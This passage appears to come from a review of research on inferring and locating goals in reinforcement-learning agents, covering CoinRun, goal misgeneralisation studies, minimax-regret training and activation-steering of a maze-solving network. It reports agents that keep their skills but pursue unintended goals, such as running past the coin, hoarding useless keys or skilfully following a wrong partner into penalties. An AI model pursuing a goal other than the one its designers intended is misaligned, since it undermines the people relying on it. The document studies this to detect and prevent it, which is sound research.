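In the T, suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 at the east end, three steps from the junction, with a discount factor of 0.9. Going east at the junction is worth 0.81. Going west and then turning back takes two extra steps and is worth 0.656, so the junction's importance is 0.154. On the last square before the goal, the importance is 0.19, so a summary based on this measure would rank the final approach above the turn. If a door locked behind any agent that turned west, the wrong turn would be worth 0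 and the junction's importance would rise to 0.81. The measure picks out moments when a mistake would be hard to undo, which may or may not be the moments that reveal a goal.

The important moments in driving are easy to recognise. Anderson and colleagues describe a study by Huang and others of self-driving agents, whose choices hardly matter on an empty highway but matter a great deal in heavy traffic. Seeing the critical moments led people to trust the better-trained of two agents more. This helps someone choose between agents, but people can tell which of two driving agents is better without knowing where either is going.

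Luss and colleagues argue that a state where the choice matters isn't necessarily one that the agent heads for. They select intermediate goals instead:

1. Find the most likely path between each pair of states when the agent follows its policy.
2. Group states that likely paths connect.
3. In each group, pick states that many of the paths out of the group pass through, and keep the picks far apart.

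On a grid of four rooms, the program's groups of states matched the rooms almost perfectly, and the states it picked were the doorways. In larger games, the program analyzes only states within a few moves of a starting position.

To test the method, the researchers trained two agents on a small Pac-Man game. One earned reward only for eating food and the other only for hunting the ghost. For each question, participants saw either the intermediate goals or an illustrated version of the rules in a VIPER decision tree, and answered "Eat", "Hunt" or "Unclear". Each person answered ten questions for each type of explanation. The researchers received 37 responses, mostly from people with technical backgrounds, and removed 5 as likely duplicates.

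People identified the agent more accurately from the intermediate goals than from the tree (p = 0.01). They answered "Unclear" less than 5% of the time with the intermediate goals and more than 25% of the time with the tree. This is one of the few experiments in which people were asked directly about an agent's purpose. However, they chose between two purposes that the researchers had named in advance, which put them in the same easy situation as the observer in the T. They did not have to come up with the idea that the agent was hunting or consider that it might be doing something else.

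### Feeling that one understands

A person can feel sure about an agent and still predict it badly, so it matters what each experiment measured.

| Study | What people had to get right | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues | The next target, and a description of the agent's method | Mental demand |
| Luss and colleagues | Whether the agent was eating or hunting | Completeness, sufficiency, satisfaction and understandability of the explanation |
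| Dragan and Srinivasa | The robot's goal | Confidence in knowing the goal |
| Dragan | A physical task shared with a robot | Trust and comfort |

In the Pac-Man study, the explanation that led to more correct answers also got the higher ratings. In Dragan's experiments, predictable and legible motion improved task performance as well as people's trust and comfort. So good performance and favorable impressions often go together, but these results are group averages and don't show whether the individuals who felt surest were right.

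Anderson and colleagues left out a confidence rating for each prediction because of time constraints, so we can't tell whether the 77% who were wrong at one decision point had any doubts. They contrast their approach with a robot study that asked viewers to answer yes or no to whether they understood the robot's objective. A viewer who was confident about the wrong objective would answer yes.

Observers can correctly predict an agent's next action without knowing its goal. When an agent is moving up the stem of a T-shaped maze, every observer can predict its next step, but none of them knows which goal it has.

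### Putting a number on a guess about purpose

Guesses from watching behaviour can be as hard to refute as the saliency-map claims that Atrey and colleagues collected. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Graphs and Intention*, use the example of a cleaning robot that stops cleaning and leaves. A person might guess that its battery is low and it is going to recharge. After only a few sightings, that guess could easily be wrong. They turn it into a probability as follows:

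1. Watch many runs, and describe each state by a few simple facts, such as "battery low" and "near the charger".
2. Count how often the robot takes each action in each state, and which state comes next.
3. State the guess as an action in a situation, such as docking when the battery is low and the charger is close.
4. From any given state, compute the probability that the robot will eventually do this.

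Suppose a robot with a low battery in the hallway reaches the charger 80% of the time, and docks 90% of the times it gets there. If it never returns after a miss, its probability of docking is 0.72. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues call this number the robot's intention to dock, and let the observer set a threshold below which to ignore it. An observer would conclude that the robot intends to dock if the threshold were 0.5, but not if it were 0.8.

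This improves on an untested hunch because anyone can trace the number back to the runs it came from. But calling it an "intention" overstates what it measures. A necessary step always scores at least as high as the goal it serves. For example, an agent can't reach the east end of the T without turning east at the junction, so "turn east" always gets a probability at least as high as "reach the east end". The number also depends on both the policy and the environment, so a sloping floor could raise it.

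The calculation also assumes that the agent's next action depends only on the facts in the description, which may not be true of an agent with memory. The counts come only from situations that arose while somebody was watching, so they can't give a probability for any other situation.

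## CoinRun: what an agent does in levels it has never seen

CoinRun is a video game in which an agent starts at the left end of a level and runs and jumps past saws, lava and moving enemies to collect a single coin at the right end. Touching an obstacle kills the agent. The coin is the only source of reward, and a level ends when the agent collects it, dies or reaches the limit of 1,000 steps.

When an agent is trained and tested in the same game, as with Breakout or Pong, a high score could come from memory as much as from skill. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) introduced CoinRun to distinguish the two. A program builds each level from a number called a seed, which determines the layout and the obstacles. Levels built this way are called procedurally generated. There are about 4.3 billion seeds, so engineers can train an agent on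 one set of levels and test it on others it has never seen.

### The gap between training levels and new ones

The generalisation gap is the difference between an agent's success on its training levels and its success on new ones. To measure it, Cobbe and colleagues trained some agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and others on an unlimited supply, giving each the same amount of practice. They compared the small network that Mnih and colleagues had used for Atari games with a deeper one from the IMPALA agent. The table gives the percentage of levels completed.

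| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

An agent trained on 100 levels succeeds on nearly all of them but fails on a third of new ones. Cobbe and colleagues were surprised by how many training levels it took to close this gap. In a maze game where the agent sees only its immediate surroundings, the gap remained even after training on 16,000 levels, with 99% success on those levels and 87% on new ones.

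They also tried several standard remedies on agents with 500 training levels, such as penalising large weights and covering random patches of the image. Adding randomness to the agent's actions during training worked best, presumably because an agent can't rely on a memorised route when random actions keep moving it off that route.

The new levels in these tests come from the same program as the training levels, and the program always puts the coin at the right-hand end. A gap of zero therefore means the agent can handle new arrangements of obstacles, but it isn't evidence that the coin affects what the agent does.

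### Reading the network's middle layer

In 2020 a team of interpretability researchers trained a CoinRun network for about 2 billion steps and tried to work out how it played. The network has no memory and receives one 64-by-64-pixel image at a time. Because a still image doesn't show motion, two small squares in the corner indicate how fast the agent is moving horizontally and vertically. The network outputs a probability for each of nine actions, and its critic estimates the chance of reaching the coin, discounted for the time it will take.

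Greydanus and colleagues had blurred parts of the screen to see what affected an Atari agent's output. The CoinRun team instead measured how much each activation in a hidden layer contributed to the critic's estimate, which they call attribution. Write a for the layer's activations and F for everything the network computes from them to get the value. The contributions are

a × (average of ∇F along the straight line from 0 to a)

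multiplied entry by entry, and together they add up to F(a) − F(0).

The average matters because an activation's effect can level off. Suppose the value rises one-for-one with an activation until the activation reaches 1, then stays flat, and the activation is now 2. The slope at 2 is zero, so a method that used only the current slope would give this activation no credit. Along the line from 0 to 2, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying this average by the activation's value of 2 gives 1, which is how much the activation has raised the value.

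The layer has 32 channels, and each responds to one kind of pattern wherever it appears in the image. The team used a standard technique to combine them into a few groups, called features, then found the game images that activated each feature most. Some features responded mainly to coins, others to saws or to enemies moving left. The team could then replay a game with every object coloured by how much it raised or lowered the critic's estimate.

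The replays helped explain why the agent failed about one level in 200. In one case, an enemy moved in front of a saw and hid it while the agent was in mid-air. The agent drifted too far right and couldn't avoid the saw when it reappeared. In another, the platform the agent was going to land on slid below the bottom of the image. A network without memory can't respond to anything that has left the image. Bad luck often contributed too, because the agent draws its actions at random from the policy's probabilities.

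The team also found that the network sometimes detected objects that weren't there. The critic's estimate once rose from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, for a coin. Another time, the estimate fell from 94% to 85% when the agent, crouching in grey-blue against a mottled background, activated the saw feature. Neither mistake lasted long enough to change what the agent did.

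### Making an agent blind to saws

Atrey and colleagues had complained that researchers read stories into coloured pictures without testing them. The CoinRun team did test theirs, by editing the network. If v is the direction in the layer's activations that corresponds to saws, they changed the next layer's weights so that it worked from

a − v (v·a) / (v·v)

which is the original activations with the saw component removed. They made a separate edit for enemies moving left, and ran each version on 10,000 levels. The table shows the percentage of levels failed, by cause.

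| Network | Saw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Edited to ignore saws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Edited to ignore enemies moving left | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |

The saw edit made fatal collisions with saws over thirty times as common and did not affect the agent's other skills. The edited network must still have had some other way of detecting saws, because it hit them less often than the original network did when the team made them invisible in the game itself (32.2% of levels). The other edit also increased collisions with enemies moving right, possibly because enemies turn around.

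The edit gives much better evidence of what triggers the agent's moves than a heat map does. The saw feature causes the agent to avoid saws. But the agent has to avoid saws whether it is trying to reach the coin or simply heading right, so the edit doesn't reveal which it is doing.

The coin feature looks more informative, because it raised the critic's estimate. However, a coin and a long wall appear together at the end of every level. In the team's example, the estimate should rise by 2% when the end comes into view. The network could add 1% for the coin and 1% for the wall, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall, and the result would be about the same. Different combinations of the two weights in the corridor with a mark on square 5 could likewise give the same result.

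### Whether varied training makes a network readable

Only the third of the network's five convolutional layers was easy to interpret. That layer locates objects, and the level generator also varies where objects are placed. The game has few simpler visual patterns and few higher-level rules, and the team found the other layers much harder to interpret.

From this they proposed the diversity hypothesis: features that people can interpret tend to arise, at a given level of abstraction, if and only if training is diverse enough at that level. A network trained on few levels of the game can rely on accidental details that make no sense to people, such as a background object that happens to mark a point halfway through one level. When there are many levels, it needs features that work in all of them. They are less confident in the "if" part, because a network may never learn a feature that varies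 in training but doesn't matter for the task.

They trained two networks at each of seven training-set sizes, measured in number of levels. Two researchers then scored eight features of each network on whether the feature consistently picked out the same objects and affected the critic in a sensible way. Every network completed more than 99% of its training levels.

| Training levels | New levels completed, two networks | Features judged interpretable, lowest to highest score |
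|---|---|---|
| 100 | 62% and 64% | 4% to 53% |
| 300 | 67% and 68% | 6% to 23% |
| 1,000 | 75% and 73% | 10% to 21% |
| 3,000 | 90% and 90% | 24% to 45% |
| 10,000 | 98% and 97% | 54% to 90% |
| 30,000 | 99% and 99% | 75% to 90% |
| 100,000 | 99% and 99% | 70% to 96% |

The trend is clear, but the scores are rough. One researcher gave 53% to one of the networks trained on 100 levels, and the other gave it 9%. They weren't told how many levels each network had trained on, but they could sometimes guess, because with few levels the critic's estimate climbed smoothly through each level, as if the network had memorised how many steps were left. The researchers also stopped scoring once the trend seemed clear, which could have exaggerated it. They call the data illustrative and the hypothesis "highly unproven".

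Some of their other results don't fit it neatly. When they tried to generate the image that would most activate each part of the network, they got only featureless clouds of colour beyond the first layer. Retraining on randomly drawn characters and objects should have helped if the problem was a lack of variety, but it made no noticeable difference. They suspect that CoinRun requires such simple visual processing that a network can always rely on small configurations of pixels.

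### Moving the coin

In all this training, the layout varied but the coin stayed at the right-hand end of the level. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 such levels, then tested them with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still jumped the gaps and dodged the enemies, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

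An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes hit it by accident, so Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent would miss the coin if it were invisible. Their agents missed it somewhat less often than that, which suggests the coin had some influence. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization*, using a different learning algorithm and a network that had memory. Their agents got almost the same average reward whether or not the moved coin was visible, so any influence was probably small.

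A surprisingly small change to training can fix this. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents became much better at going to it, and more random placement helped further. Shah and colleagues placed the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training, and their agents then coped with coins anywhere in the level. Varying the coin's position made the difference in both cases. The original agents had already trained on a huge variety of levels, but without that variation.

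The group that moved the coin also tested the interpretability team's published network on levels with the coin moved. This network, whose coin feature had raised the critic's estimate, ran past the coin too. The attribution maps generally gave the moved coin no positive value. Coins now appeared in several features, some of them mixed with saws or coloured ground, so how the network detects a coin may depend on what surrounds it.

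A member of the interpretability team then pointed out that the network had trained on the original version of CoinRun, while the moved-coin levels came from a later version without the two speed squares. The images were therefore unfamiliar in more ways than the coin's position. He also noted that the group had used the moved-coin levels both to select the main features and to measure their effect. The coin feature might still have had an effect, but one too small for it to be selected. Selecting the features on ordinary levels and measuring their effect on the moved-coin levels would show whether this had happened.

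These are good reasons to distrust the feature analysis, but they don't affect the main result, because Langosco and colleagues trained and tested their own agents on the later version. The same commenter had no doubt that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level.

### A wall that the agent can run through

Even that description needed correcting. A tall wall marks the end of each level, and the coin had always been beside it. So an agent that runs to the end might be heading for the wall or just moving right.

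Langosco and colleagues first examined the critic, using 950 images from different stages of levels, some with a coin in view and some without. The critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. Attribution maps also highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin, so the critic seems to respond to the wall.

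To test the actor, the researchers built levels where the agent could pass through the end wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it ran through and kept going right. In the run they show in detail, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin would normally be. An actor that sought out what the critic rated highly would have stopped there or turned back.

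The actor and the critic share most of their network and learned from the same games, yet they generalised differently. This difference could not have appeared during training, because episodes ended at the coin and no agent ever got past the wall. Because the two can differ, the critic is poor evidence of where an agent is heading. The bright tunnel on the Breakout agent's map is weak evidence for the same reason, since that map also came from the critic.

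"Move right" fits the 114 runs better than "go to the wall", but so do other descriptions. An agent that gets as far as it can from its starting point would have made the same runs, and so would one that presses right unless something is in the way. Langosco and colleagues accept that other goals might explain the behaviour, but argue that for their purposes it is enough that one plausible wrong goal explains it.

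### What goal misgeneralisation means

An agent can fail in a new environment in two different ways. One is a loss of competence. In a conference presentation, Langosco and colleagues showed a CoinRun agent that could no longer play properly because they had changed the contrast of the image. The other is goal misgeneralisation, in which the agent keeps its skills but behaves as if it had been trained for something else. The agent that runs past the coin still runs and jumps as well as before, but it now earns little reward. This can happen even when the reward itself is correct, as it was here.

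The distinction matters because a competent agent can do more damage. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and trained with a partner that knew the order. When they turned the agent's visual input upside down, it got stuck, which did little harm. When they gave it a partner that always took a wrong order, it followed skilfully and collected repeated penalties, doing far worse than an agent moving at random. It received its past rewards as an input, so it had the information needed to detect that the order was wrong.

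Langosco and colleagues make the definition precise by comparing two explanations of a run. Either the agent is pursuing some goal, with occasional errors, or it is a "device" that just follows a fixed rule from observations to actions. They average the probability of the run over many possible goals, then over many possible rules. A policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment and its runs are, on average, more probable under the goals than under the rules.

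They tried this on simulated runs in a 20-by-20 grid. The calculated probability that the agent was goal-directed was 0.9999 when it headed for the place where the goal used to be, and 0.07 when it wandered until it happened to meet a memorised path.

The method separates purposeful-looking runs from aimless ones, but its results depend on which rules are allowed. In the grid, a device could detect only the kind of square in front of it. An agent following a table that lists one move for every square could also reach the old goal from anywhere, and this test would count it as goal-directed. That may be fine as a definition of behaviour, but it is not evidence of a goal inside the agent. Langosco and colleagues also say that it is hard to choose a sensible list of possible goals, and that the calculation quickly becomes impossible in large environments.

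Shah and colleagues use a looser definition. The agent's behaviour in the new setting must fit some goal other than the intended one, and the agent must be able to do the intended task there after a little more training. They state that several goals can fit the same behaviour and that the agent need not represent any of them.

It is unclear whether the CoinRun agent meets the requirement about further training, because it may not recognise a coin unless the coin is next to the end wall. An agent that would go to any coin it recognised could then make the same runs as an agent to which coins are irrelevant. The fix with 2% random coins doesn't show which kind of agent this is, because those agents had random coins from the start of training. A better test would be to train a finished agent on levels with moved coins and measure how quickly it learned to collect them.

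Sometimes no simple goal fits an agent's behaviour. In another experiment, Shah and colleagues trained an agent that collected apples for reward and could collect shields to protect itself from monsters. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always present. In test episodes of 200 steps, the agent kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, when it had no use for them. It collected fewer than an agent that always preferred shields would have, but more than one that collected them only for protection. Any goal ascribed to this agent would have to fall between those two, and would be only a rough summary of its behaviour.

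### How many telling levels are enough

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why a few levels that distinguish the intended goal from a wrong one may not be enough to train out the wrong one. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1, and the two goals call for different behaviour in only a fraction α of the training levels. An agent that pursues the wrong goal everywhere still does perfectly in the other levels, so its average return is at most α below the best possible. If training stops within ε of the best possible average return, and α is no larger than ε, the agent can still pursue the wrong goal.

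When the coin is moved in 2% of levels, for example, ignoring it lowers the average reward by at most 0.02. That difference was evidently enough for the CoinRun agents to learn from. Langosco and colleagues didn't test smaller shares, though, and the threshold varies between tasks. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents in three simple maze games, ordinary training needed about 1% of levels to be informative in one game and about 10% in the other two.

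They propose training on regret, which is the return of the best policy for a level minus the return the agent got. Even if moved coins are rare, an agent that runs past one has high regret in that level. A program can therefore store the levels where regret seems highest and train the agent on them. In theory, an agent whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable is also within ε of the best return under any mix of the available levels, which rules out a wrong goal that would lower its return by more than ε.

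In practice it depends on measuring regret well. When the program could calculate the best possible return exactly, the strongest version worked in all three games, even if only one level in 100,000 was informative. The best possible return is usually unknown, so the program uses the highest return recorded on that level instead. In a game with keys and chests, agents rarely did well on the informative levels even by chance, so the recorded returns gave little sign that they could have done better. There, the same version did worse than ordinary training.

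The method also works only if someone has made informative levels possible. If the generator never moves the coin, most versions of the method have no such levels to find. A version that edits levels can sometimes create them, but only if its edits are allowed to move the coin. The reward also has to be correct in these unusual levels, which designers are least likely to have thought about.

### Predicting the goal from the training

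All these results explain a wrong goal after someone has seen it. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict the wrong goal from the agent's training history. They trained agents in small mazes to reach an object with a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross, and trained most of them again on a second object. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which one it reached first.

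The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent, and these scores predicted the more frequent choice in 90% of the pairs that they hadn't used to calculate the scores. Training didn't require this consistency, since the agents had only one object to aim for. Shape usually influenced their choices more than colour did, whereas an agent in one of the maze experiments by Langosco and colleagues mostly chose colour over shape. The agents also kept goals from the first round of training after the second.

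Their model of how this happens is simple enough to work through by hand. An object's value to the agent is the sum of the values of its features. Training on an object raises the values of its features until the total reaches a fixed target, and the more noticeable features rise faster. Suppose the target is 5 and shapes rise four times as fast as colours. (The numbers are invented, and the full model also lets training on one feature affect the value of another.)

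| Training | Cross | Ring | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Red ring | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 4 | 3.2 | 1.8 |

In the last row, the agent starts its second round with red already worth 1, so the ring and red can gain only 4 more between them. The ring ends up with less value than it would have had alone, red ends up with more, and the cross keeps all its value. Brown and Young found all three effects in real agents. In this example, an agent whose latest training used only red rings would choose a blue cross over a blue ring about 69% of the time.

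The model uses the same 57 adjustable numbers for all 298 agents. Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one round of training, and it then predicted the choices of agents with two rounds better than the alternatives they tried. But a version that ignored the order of training did almost as well, so the order seems to account for little of the variation overall. They used only one kind of network and one learning algorithm, and trained each agent just once.

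A model like this could only predict that the CoinRun agent would run past the coin if somebody had listed position among the features. It also describes each agent with ten numbers. Brown and Young calculate these by simulating the agent's training, without examining any of the 4.8 million parameters in its network.

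## The maze and the cheese: looking for a goal inside a network

Unlike Brown and Young, another group looked inside a network, searching the activations of a single maze-solving agent for whatever makes it go to one place instead of another. The network came from other experiments by Langosco and colleagues, in which a mouse has to find a piece of cheese.

### Cheese in the corner

Each training maze had a new layout, but the cheese was always in the top right corner. Reaching the cheese earned a reward of 10 and ended the episode. When Langosco and colleagues put the cheese in random places, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. As with the coin in CoinRun, the object had always been in the same location during training.

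They also trained agents with the cheese at a random spot in a region at the corner, and varied the region's size from 1 to 16. The larger the region, the better the agents did when the cheese could be anywhere. But the agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, which surprised the researchers. This is possibly because an agent can do well in these mazes by heading for the corner first and looking for the cheese only when it gets near. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of levels had helped a lot, but those coins could be anywhere in the level.

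### A yellow gem or a red line

In another variant, the agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in the maze. Langosco and colleagues then gave it mazes with a yellow gem and a red line, so it had to choose between the colour and the shape it had trained on. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those where the red line blocked the way to the gem.

An agent's apparent preference for colour over shape can depend on which colours it is shown. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) investigated this preference by training over 1,000 agents in a smaller maze. The original comparison wasn't quite fair, because the program shrinks each image before the agent receives it, which made lines disappear about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. After they redrew the objects to fix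 this, most agents still chose the yellow gem over the red line, but many chose the line when it was green instead of red.

Their explanation is that the agents receive each image as three grids of brightness values, one each for red, green and blue. A yellow object is bright in both the red and green grids, so an agent can learn to find the yellow line using either one. In the green grid, a green line looks just like the yellow line from training, so an agent that relies on that grid goes for the green line, while an agent that relies on the red grid goes for the gem. The first agent would seem to choose by shape and the second by colour, although they differ only in which grid they use.

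Which grid an agent uses depends on the random seed, the number that determines its initial weights and its training mazes. Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested the explanation by checking whether agents that chose a green line over a red one also chose the yellow gem over the red line. They tended to, but this accounted for only 56% of the variation, so something else matters too. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and still navigated well. An engineer who trained only one agent could not tell whether it was typical.

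### Collecting keys that open nothing

The third experiment involved a maze with keys and chests. Opening a chest uses up one key, and only opened chests earn a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. In testing, Langosco and colleagues used twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless.

The agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chests, even though the detour only delayed its reward. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displays in the top right of the screen, instead of opening the remaining chests.

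In training, every key could open a chest, so collecting all the keys was a good strategy. Keys also came earlier than the reward, which probably made them easier to learn about. Unlike the corner in the cheese experiment, which was just where the reward happened to be, a key was a means of getting the reward. The agent kept collecting keys after they had stopped being useful.

### When the mouse goes for the cheese

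In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of the cheese networks in detail. It has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, and it was trained on mazes with the cheese somewhere in the 5-by-5 region at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to it and sometimes goes to the top-right corner.

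To find out what makes the difference, they collected 5,239 runs in mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at some square, which they call the decision square. The mazes have no loops, so there is only one direct route to each place. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these runs, so someone who always guessed "cheese" would be right that often. A statistical model using three distances was right 82.4% of the time:

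- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right-hand corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

The agent was less likely to go for the cheese as each distance increased. The distance to the corner matters most, since accuracy falls to 75.9% without it. Leaving out either of the other two distances lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point, partly because they overlap so much.

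The third distance, the straight line from the decision square to the cheese, shouldn't matter to an agent trying to reach the cheese quickly, since cheese just behind a wall may be a long walk away. Mini and colleagues take its effect as a sign that seeing cheese nearby activates the pursuit of it. They are more confident about the effect of the number of steps, and their results for other networks support this caution. In all 13 networks trained with regions of different sizes, the agent was less likely to pursue the cheese when it was more steps away or farther from the corner. The straight-line distance from the decision square had no effect in three of these networks and a slight effect in the opposite direction in a fourth.

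Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the layout of the maze affects which one it pursues. The figures show that the choice isn't just random, but they would also fit a single rule, such as going toward the corner and detouring to any cheese that is close enough. Looking inside the network helps to tell these explanations apart.

### Eleven channels that track the cheese

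A layer about halfway through the network produces 128 grids of numbers, called channels. Each grid is 16 by 16, for 32,768 activations in total, and each position in a grid corresponds to a position in the maze. Mini and colleagues moved the cheese around and looked at how the grids changed. In 11 of the channels, a patch of positive values moved with the cheese.

A channel can follow the cheese without affecting what the agent does, so they tested the channels by swapping activations between mazes:

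1. Run the network on maze A, with the mouse at the decision square, and note the most likely action.
2. Run it on maze B and save the values in the 11 channels.
3. Run it on maze A again, but replace the values in those channels with the ones from maze B.

If the channels affect the agent only by encoding the cheese's position, the swap should change nothing when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. When the positions differ, the agent in maze A should act as if its cheese were where the cheese is in maze B.

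Across 200 mazes, the most likely action changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place and in 11% when it was in the same place. The new position will often require the same step as the old one, so the 40% isn't a success rate. The 11% suggests that the channels also carry some information about other things, such as walls.

A less publicised test in the appendix gave weaker results. Mini and colleagues measured the average change in action probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes.

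| Channels swapped | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Small average effects are expected because the agent has no real choice on most squares of a corridor. But the swap still had 70% as much effect with the cheese in the same place as with the cheese in a random place. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that this difference is somewhat smaller than it should be if the channels tracked only the cheese. So the channels affect the agent through the cheese's position, most clearly at the decision square, but also in other ways.

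### Redirecting the mouse with one number

In one experiment, Mini and colleagues changed a single activation. They picked a position in channel 55, one of the 11 channels, and set its value to 5.5, without changing the network's weights or the image of the maze. The mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

To measure how well this worked, they calculated a score for every square of many mazes, after removing the cheese. The score is based on the probability of each step on the direct route to the target:

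score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

This is the geometric mean, a kind of average that makes short and long routes comparable. For a three-step route with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36 and the score is 0.71. On 13-by-13 mazes, editing channel 55 gave an average score of 0.647, and editing all 11 channels raised it to 0.695.

These numbers are average probabilities per step, not the share of attempts in which the mouse arrived. With a probability of 0.65 at every step, the mouse would complete a direct route of 20 steps about once in 5,500 attempts, although it might still get there after some wrong turns. The average also combines squares that the mouse reaches easily with others that it hardly ever reaches. The farther a target was from the route to the top right-hand corner, the less often the edit worked. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*,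 an online post on the same research, describes the method as reliable for targets in the upper right and less so elsewhere.

Real cheese attracted the mouse more strongly than either edit did. Mini and colleagues infer that other, unidentified parts of the network also respond to cheese, which fits with the finding that editing 11 channels worked slightly better than editing one. The network seems to store the cheese's position in several places, so the unedited places counteract an edit to any one of them. The mouse also often ignores real cheese that is far from the corner, so the edits don't account for all the failures.

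### Subtracting the cheese

Mini and colleagues also tried changing the whole layer at once. They ran the network on a maze with cheese, ran it again on the same maze without cheese, and subtracted the second set of activations from the first. The result, which they call the cheese vector, is the difference that the cheese makes to this layer. They could then add any multiple of it as the mouse moved through the maze:

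new activations = original activations + α × cheese vector

With α at −1, the mouse became much less likely to turn toward the cheese. In most of their examples, it acted just as it did when there was no cheese in the maze. A vector from one maze also worked in another if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. Setting α to +1 had little effect.

They made a similar vector for the corner by comparing a maze with a version in which a path led all the way to the top right. Adding this vector made the mouse more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it didn't make the mouse less likely to go there. When they added the corner vector and subtracted the cheese vector at the same time, the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner.

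The combined edit is good evidence that the cheese and the corner influence the agent in partly separate ways, which a single fixed route to the corner would not explain. The cheese vector works more like a switch for whether the network detects cheese at a certain spot than a control on how strongly the agent pursues it. Adding the vector made no difference when the network had already detected the cheese, but it should have strengthened the pursuit if the vector controlled that strength.

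### Is it a goal?

Mini and colleagues describe the channels as goal representations and compare them to a "motivational API", a set of controls for the agent's motives. But the channels may only record where the cheese is. If so, changing them could send the agent to the wrong place even though they don't contain its goal of reaching the cheese.

The edits can't settle this, because they would redirect the mouse in either case. The CoinRun network had a feature that tracked saws, and removing it changed what the agent did, but nobody would say that the agent's goal was saws. The difference between approaching cheese and avoiding saws must come from how later layers use the information, and the edits to the maze network left those layers unchanged. One test would be to train the agent a little more with a penalty for reaching the cheese. If the 11 channels still tracked the cheese while the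 mouse ran away from it, they would be better described as a record of the cheese's position.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) raise a broader objection in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They discuss a definition by MacDermott and colleagues, under which a mouse has the goal of reaching cheese to the extent that we can predict its moves well by assuming it acts optimally to get there. They point out that someone has to specify the goal first, and that there are endless ways to do so. The mouse might be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or whatever will relieve its hunger. Looking inside the network doesn't avoid the problem, because researchers still have to decide what to look for. They conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively and that any measurement only shows how well a chosen model fits the agent.

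They are right that the observer chooses the descriptions, but some descriptions predict the mouse's behavior better than others. "Goes to the cheese" fails in more than a quarter of the mazes with a decision square. "Goes to the cheese if it is close and not too far from the corner" does better. Only "goes toward whatever position is active in channel 55" predicts that the mouse will sometimes run to an empty square after an edit. Experiments can test these predictions even if nobody agrees on what "goal" means.

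This network seems to have at least two tendencies, one toward the cheese and one toward the corner, with the maze affecting which one the agent follows. The 11 channels are part of how the cheese-seeking tendency works. The researchers found that these channels hold some of the network's information about the cheese's position. Calling them "the goal" overstates this finding, because it suggests that they are what makes the agent seek cheese.

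Other networks may be harder to redirect. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) applies a similar swapping method to a language model that moves around a grid. The model's activations contain information about the positions of the agent and its target, but edits to just one layer don't easily steer the model.

### Several targets in one network

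A maze with one piece of cheese can't show how a network switches between targets. Later researchers therefore used Heist, a maze game in which the agent opens locks on the way to a gem by collecting up to three keys, always in the order blue, green, red. They trained a smaller network with five convolutional layers.

They expected that it might have separate channels for separate targets, like the channels for cheese. When they put each of the four items in turn at the end of the same corridor, they found that mostly the same channels responded to all of them, but at different strengths. (The first layer did have some channels that detected particular items.)

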